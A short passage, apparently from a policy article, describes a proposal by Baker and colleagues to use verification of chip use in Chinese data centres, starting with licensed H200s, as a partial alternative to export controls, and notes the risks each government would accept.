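Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could eventually replace some export controls. If American officials could confirm that a Chinese data centre used its chips only for permitted work, Washington could sell that centre more chips instead of relying on a nationwide ban. Licensed H200s would be a reasonable place to try this, since buyers already have to accept conditions on who uses them. Washington would have to risk selling chips it could not take back, and Beijing would have to allow foreign monitoring in data centres run by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.
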